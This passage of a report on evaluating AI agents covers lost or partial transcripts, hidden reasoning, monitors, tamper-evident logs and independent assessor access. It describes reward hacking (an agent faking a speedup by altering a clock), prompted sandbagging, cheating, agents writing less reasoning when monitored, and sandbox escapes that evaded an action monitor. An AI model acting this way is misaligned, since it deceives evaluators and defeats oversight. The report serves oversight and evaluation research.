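A program's recovered output shows what the program printed, but not whether the agent saw it. The researchers asked separately whether a simulation had printed the right value, whether that value appeared in anything the agent read, and whether the agent chose it as its answer. An agent may, for example, save a long report to a file and open only part of it. Without a record of what the scaffold sent to the model, a reviewer can show that the value existed but not that the agent overlooked it. Nor does a correct answer show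 that the agent saw the value, because agents sometimes chose the right option without seeing it.

The same limit applies when the missing part of a tool result contained a warning. Evaluators can still claim that the agent modified a database, but not that it did so despite the warning.

A transcript that ends early is most misleading when a reviewer treats it as complete. In the example with a 1 in 30,000 chance of an attempt at each step, a reviewer who read only the first 1,000 of 3,000 steps would find an attempt in 3.3 percent of runs, although 9.5 percent would contain one. METR could not say what share of its transcripts from the OpenAI incident ended early, so its counts of behaviour late in those runs could be too low by an unknown amount.

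Software can help prevent this mistake. Inspect marks each log as started, successful, cancelled or failed, and UK AISI advises users to check this status before analysing the results. By default, a function that reads all the runs in a log stops with an error if the evaluation did not finish. Users can override this, for example to investigate a crash, but they then have to remember that the file may not contain every run that took place.

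### When the reasoning is hidden or summarised

If a provider hides the reasoning trace, the evaluator still has the agent's tool calls, messages and submission. How much the missing trace matters depends on the behaviour being evaluated. METR tested this with MALT, a dataset of 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models. It includes 103 runs in which agents, without being prompted to, pursued a good score by exploiting the scoring or ignoring the task's constraints, which is known as reward hacking.

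Because METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage tasks in various ways, which produced 1,505 runs. Claude mentioned these instructions in many of its reasoning traces, which would have revealed the sandbagging, so METR had another model edit the mentions out.

The best monitors caught 87 percent of the reward hacking and 78 percent of the sandbagging when they had access to the reasoning traces and false alarms were limited to 5 percent of benign runs. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect.

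The likely reason is that reward hacking has to appear in what the agent does. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program changed the clock so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly, and that change is visible in its code. In a sandbagging run, the agent planned to make a subtle error in its calculation when decrypting a password. Without the agent's reasoning, the error would look like an ordinary bug.

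The evidence for this difference is limited. Few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so METR could not measure the effect precisely. Part of the drop for sandbagging follows from the labels, which cover behaviour that may appear only in the reasoning, such as speculating about the purpose of the task. The prompted agents also tended to state their plans openly, and an agent that really wanted to hide its ability might not. METR says evaluators should not rely on transcripts to catch sandbagging, even transcripts that include the reasoning. An evaluator without reasoning traces can therefore still make a fairly strong claim about reward hacking, but a claim that no agent sandbagged would be weak even with them.

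A monitor can also miss visible evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini read the run with the altered clock and scored it 0 for reward hacking, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

Summaries may preserve much of the information a monitor uses. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning traces in several ways, including as summaries no more than half as long as the originals, and the monitors performed about as well as before. But the summarising model was told to keep all the key information. A provider may write its summaries for other purposes and leave out key information, so METR's result is only weak support for relying on providers' summaries.

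AISI's study of attempted cheating shows how to limit a claim when some of a model's reasoning is unavailable. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It could still report how often they attempted to cheat because its monitor had access to their actions, but it left both models out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. The study therefore shows that both models sometimes attempted to cheat, but not how often either considered whether it was cheating.

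### When the agent never wrote the reasoning down

Even with full access, an evaluator may find no reasoning to read. The models in AISI's study often wrote nothing about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much it reasons before each step, and it rarely produced a reasoning trace for the specific action AISI had flagged. An evaluator who finds no reasoning about an action should therefore record whether the provider hid it or the model never wrote it. In either case, the evaluator can't conclude that the model didn't consider the action.

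That conclusion is becoming even harder to justify. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

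*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes a test of how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Models can therefore now do a substantial amount of thinking that leaves no trace in a transcript, so the absence of a plan from a transcript is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model had no plan. The test covered only maths problems, so it doesn't show that models plan misconduct silently.

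Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to do this when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models do it without being told to. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. An evaluator may therefore get a less informative record from agents that know someone will read it.

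OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their ability to control what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

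Actions remain visible, but reviewing them is also getting harder. In another AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so its undetected escapes came to about 16 percent of all its runs. Neither figure estimates what customers would see, because the researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the escapes it missed were also recorded, and it failed to recognise them, so "the monitor found nothing" is now a weaker claim than "a careful reviewer found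 nothing".

### Running the evaluation again

Rerunning an evaluation is a good response to a lost transcript for many purposes. A new set of runs with complete records may be better than the old set for estimating how often an agent makes a forbidden attempt. But new runs can't establish what happened in the lost run.

Suppose an evaluator reruns a task whose transcript was lost 20 times and finds a forbidden attempt in three of the new runs. The estimated rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent, but the evaluator still can't tell whether the original run contained an attempt. If none of the 20 new runs contained one, the underlying rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without an attempt, and even then the original run could have been a rare exception.

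The new runs also have to match the old ones. Inspect can use a saved log to produce a configuration file for rerunning the evaluation. The file contains the original task, model name, prompts and settings. This requires at least part of the log to have survived, and it can't bring back a model that the provider has replaced, which can happen without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that an update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds when it removed a setting for o3 and o4-mini. A scaffold may also fail without an error message, and the rerun then gives a low score that looks like a real result.

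An evaluator can check for such changes by first rerunning some tasks whose original transcripts survive. If the agent's pass rate, number of steps and use of tools are similar to those in the original transcripts, the rerun is more likely to be a fair guide to the lost runs. If they differ, any estimate from the new runs applies only to the current system.

### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it did takes little effort, but it is usually impossible once the transcript is gone, because a language model's memory of a run is normally the conversation itself. Without that conversation, a new copy of the model has no information about the run and can only guess what a model like it might have done. An evaluator therefore has to ask while the conversation still exists and save the answer.

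Even then, the agent's answer is poor evidence, as AISI's study of cheating showed. An admission is still a reason to investigate, particularly if it includes details an evaluator can check, such as a file name or web address. A denial adds very little. If 10 percent of runs contained cheating and agents admitted to half of those cases, with no false confessions, a denial would lower the chance of cheating only from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

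### Network logs and final files

Records kept outside the harness can survive a crash that destroys the transcript, and an agent inside the test environment may be unable to alter them. They can also capture actions missing from the transcript. For example, when an agent starts a program on an outside server, the transcript contains the command that started it but not necessarily what the program did next. AISI's security alert, described above, detected activity of this kind.

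Network logs can narrow the bounds on missing runs. In the example of 500 runs, suppose the forbidden action is connecting to the internet, and the evaluator has complete network logs for 150 of the 200 runs without transcripts. If those logs show no successful or blocked outside connections, only 50 runs remain unaccounted for, and the worst case falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. This holds only if every attempt would have left an entry in the log. If the forbidden action were opening the grader's folder on the same machine, the network logs would not help.

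A network log typically shows when a machine connected, to what address, and how much data it sent. It may not include the content, and it doesn't show why the agent made the connection. A connection to a code-hosting site could mean that the agent downloaded a permitted package or copied a published solution.

Final files are better evidence of what the agent produced than of where an answer came from. An evaluator can run the submitted code, compare it with a known solution, or check whether the tests have changed. If the agent's code contains the grader's expected answer as a fixed value, the file alone is good evidence of a shortcut.

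*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) separates these sources of evidence in its instructions to LLM judges. One version gives the judge only the machine's record, including the text on each screen, the changes between screens and the original contents of the files. Another gives only the agent's reasoning and the code it ran. A judge with the machine's record can check whether an email left the outbox but can't read why the agent sent it. A judge with only the agent's account can't confirm that the email left, and is instructed to say when the account can't settle a question instead of assuming that the account is true.

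Human reviewers can apply the same rule to a damaged record. Suppose the transcript is missing, a test has been deleted from the final files, and the network log has no outside connections. A reviewer can report that something removed the test during the run and that the log shows no sign of internet use. The reviewer would have to rule out the harness and the set-up script before saying that the agent removed the test, and would need evidence from the run itself to say that it did so in order to pass. A failed test result that the agent read before deleting the file would be one example of such evidence.

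## Publishing transcripts, restricting access and showing they are unaltered

The organisation that ran a test may keep even a complete transcript private. Outsiders can use the transcript to check a claim only if they can read it and have reason to trust it. The evaluator could have edited the file, withheld other runs, or repeated the test until the result looked good.

### Four forms of access

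CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that third parties can find cheating and confirm that different evaluations ran under the same conditions. An evaluator who wants to keep some tasks secret can share a representative subset. If the evaluator can't share even a subset, for instance because the benchmark is private, CAISI suggests publishing the settings and review methods. Another option, which several AI companies used in 2026, is to let named reviewers see internal records under an agreement that limits what the reviewers publish.

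| Form of access | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Any claim about the recorded runs, including questions the evaluator never asked | That the set is complete and unaltered |
| Representative subset | Common behaviours, and whether the evaluator's labels are reasonable | That the sample is fair, and any claim about rare incidents |
| Named reviewers | The reviewers' stated methods and conclusions | The reviewers' skill and independence, and the completeness of what they saw |
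| Methods alone | Whether the set-up and the review were sensible | Everything that happened in the runs |

The value of a published subset of transcripts depends on who picks it and how. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain an attempt at a forbidden action, a random sample of 100 would miss all 20 only 12 percent of the time. An evaluator who picks the 100 by hand can leave out all 20, even though every published transcript is genuine.

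Publishing an evaluation's methods is useful even without the transcripts. CAISI had to work out from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, which it could have learned from one line in a published configuration. But readers can't tell from the methods alone whether the agents followed the rules.

### What publication can expose

A transcript of a successful run usually contains the solution, so a model that trains on it, or finds it online during a test, may pass without solving the task itself. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers release solution write-ups only on request or protect them against automated scraping, and the same precautions suit transcripts. For example, an evaluator can encrypt the archive and print the password next to the download link. People can then open it easily, but a program that collects web text for training gets unreadable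 data. An agent looking for the answer could still read the password and open the archive. Transcripts add little risk for benchmarks whose answers are already public.

Personal data is mainly a problem when agents act on live systems, as in the incidents of July 2026. Software can remove much of it, but a tool that finds 99 percent of the 5,000 personal details in a large archive would still leave 50 in the published files. A subset that people have checked by hand is safer to publish.

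A transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain working instructions for repeating it. Removing the attack code can also remove the evidence that the attack worked. Publishing only the failed runs would be safer but would make the agent look less capable than it is. Restricting access to named reviewers is the best option for these records, because they can read the code without passing it on.

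Competitors can also train their own models to imitate the agent in a transcript. Raw reasoning is the most sensitive part because many providers hide or summarise it, so competitors can't buy it. Tool calls and final messages are less sensitive, since a paying customer could collect far more of them than a benchmark archive contains. An evaluator could therefore publish the actions and withhold the reasoning. Readers could still check most claims about what the agent did, but not whether it had considered doing something else.

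Publishing full transcripts makes the most sense for released models tested on public benchmarks with simulated data. The case for it is weakest for attack tests and unreleased models, though outsiders may have the most reason to want those transcripts.

### Leaderboards with public logs

SWE-bench keeps all official leaderboard submissions in a public repository, along with their logs and trajectories. According to Kirgis and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, have also begun to release logs with their scores.

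To list ways in which scores mislead, Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs from leaderboards including SWE-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They grouped the problems they found and compared them with reports from evaluators such as METR and CAISI. Their study shows how much people can learn from runs that others paid for. It is weaker evidence that outsiders scrutinized the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because Kapoor helped build that leaderboard and is also an author of the study.

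A leaderboard that asks entrants for trajectories still depends on their honesty if they run the agents themselves. An entrant could run each task five times and upload only the trajectory from the best run, and every uploaded trajectory would be genuine. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team avoided this problem by running the agents itself.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Instead, it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members get roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own staff who assess risk. METR may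 publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

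Readers of that assessment therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer could reasonably have read it differently.

The arrangement allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers would have less reason to trust an evaluator that published only agreement.

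Anthropic had more power to restrict an earlier review, but used it less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had far less confidential evidence to reveal. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but they may be unable to publish more of it.

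Reviewers can also report that redactions did not affect their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra considers talk of auditing premature because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. AI evaluators don't yet have agreed rules like those that let an accountant give a useful opinion on confidential books, and such rules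 are hard to develop if other researchers can't see the evidence.

This argument is stronger for broad judgments, such as whether a model is safe to use, than for narrow factual claims. If METR reports that a transcript contains a command to open a forbidden folder, readers can understand the finding without a theory of AI risk, but they still have to trust that METR read the transcript correctly.

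### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce has published its own terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
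| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal activity | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Training and evaluation runs, checkpoints and monitoring records from that training run |
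| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

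The bar on internal models is a serious limit. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had cheated in many evaluation runs, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. Readers therefore can't infer anything about unreleased models from the absence of such a finding in the report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo may publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can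 say so. In the same document, Apollo calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

The employee rule makes transcripts more important. If an engineer tells Apollo that an agent tried to disable a monitor, Apollo could establish this from the run's transcript without OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI could still ask for a redaction.

Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but only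 two assessors seem to be allowed such conversations. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

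What an assessor can establish about agents' attempts depends heavily on who chooses the transcripts. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed training run and can sample from it, so it can estimate how often a behaviour occurred there. An assessor that receives a set chosen by the company can confirm what is in that set but can't estimate how often a behaviour occurred in the remaining transcripts. Even a company acting in good faith can overlook some transcripts, as Anthropic did in its first search.

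Access to transcripts also doesn't let a reviewer repeat the test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a conference that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

### Evidence that a log is genuine

A log file is ordinary data, so anyone who controls it can change a score, delete a message or invent a whole run. Several safeguards make this harder, though each covers only part of the problem.

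| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Who made a recorded change, and when | That there were no unrecorded changes |
| Cryptographic hash | That the file has not changed since the evaluator published the hash | That the file was accurate or complete at that time |
| Provider request identifier | That a model call took place, if the provider confirms it | That the tool results were real, or that there were no other runs |
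| Advance registration | That the published runs match the plan | That there were no private trial runs |

An edit history is mostly useful among people who trust each other. It lets a colleague see that someone changed a score from 0 to 1 after finding a fault in the grader. But someone who wants to deceive can open the file in a different program and change the score without the history recording it, unless the history is on a system they don't control.

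A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file almost certainly changes the hash, and with modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The evaluator publishes the hash when the run ends, and a reader who later receives the transcript can recalculate it to check that the file hasn't changed. The evaluator has to publish the hash somewhere they don't control, or they could replace both the file and the hash.

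One published hash can cover thousands of transcripts. The evaluator hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left, right)

Repeating this leaves a single hash at the top. For 10,000 transcripts there are 14 levels of pairs, since 2^14 is 16,384. To prove that one transcript was in the original set while keeping the other 9,999 private, the evaluator releases that transcript and 14 hashes, which total 448 bytes at 32 bytes each.

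The same method works within a transcript. If the evaluator hashes each message separately, they can later replace a message that contains a password with its hash. A reader can confirm that the visible messages are unchanged and see how many are hidden. Short messages need random characters added before hashing, because otherwise a reader could guess the hidden text and test each guess against the hash.

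A hash doesn't protect against a record that was false from the start. A hash taken after the OpenAI incident would have matched the transcripts even though they contained falsified tool results. Hashing each message as it arrives, on a machine the agent can't reach, is safer, but the harness may still save a false result that the agent's own program produced.

If an evaluator publishes a transcript from another company's model with the provider's request identifiers, the provider may be able to confirm that it received those requests and sent those replies. Each request includes the earlier tool results, so the provider can also confirm which results the model received. It can't confirm that a command produced that output, because the command ran on the evaluator's machine. When an AI company tests its own model, it is both evaluator and provider, so the identifiers add no independent evidence.

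None of this prevents an evaluator from selecting favourable runs. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its score in a single evaluation will typically differ from 50 percent by about 5 points through chance. If the evaluator repeats the evaluation ten times and publishes the best result, the expected score is nearly 58 percent. All 100 published transcripts would be genuine, with matching hashes and valid request identifiers.

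Safety claims are even easier to manufacture this way. If an agent makes a forbidden attempt in 2 percent of runs, the chance that 50 runs contain none is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

An evaluator who repeated the set until one came out clean would need fewer than three tries on average.

Advance registration makes this kind of selection harder. Before starting, the evaluator publishes the tasks, the model version, the scaffold, the limits, the number of runs and the rules for excluding any of them. If the plan lists 500 runs and only 460 appear, readers can ask about the other 40. But the evaluator can still run everything privately first and register only the plans that worked. A model provider could check for this by listing all the requests from the evaluator's account, though the trial runs might have used another account. An independent evaluator is a stronger safeguard if it also reports every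 run.

These methods work better together, especially when an evaluator can't publish everything. An evaluator could register 1,000 runs, publish a single hash of all the transcripts, and then use a public lottery draw to select 100 for release. Because the hash came before the draw, the evaluator could not have changed a transcript or swapped it for a better one after learning that it would be released. The sample would still be too small to rule out rare incidents, and it would not reveal runs outside the registered plan.

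Most published evaluations don't need all of these precautions. A university group that compares agents on a public benchmark has some incentive to select good results, but others can rerun the test. The precautions matter more when a company uses an evaluation to justify releasing its own model and nobody else can run the test.

### Duties to keep or share records

The laws and codes on frontier AI deal mainly with reports and test results, and only partly with transcripts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering transcripts. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories commit to keeping descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also agree to give the regulator,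 the EU's AI Office, random samples of inputs and outputs from relevant evaluations, which can include trajectories.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years. The five-year requirement covers only information redacted from a published document, so it does not require a developer to keep a transcript that was never in the document.

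New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so the final duties may differ from those in the June text. Even the June version was meant to let others repeat a test, and a rerun can't show what an agent did the first time.

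The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge does not specify which records an auditor sees, so a company could keep it while showing the auditor only summaries. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.
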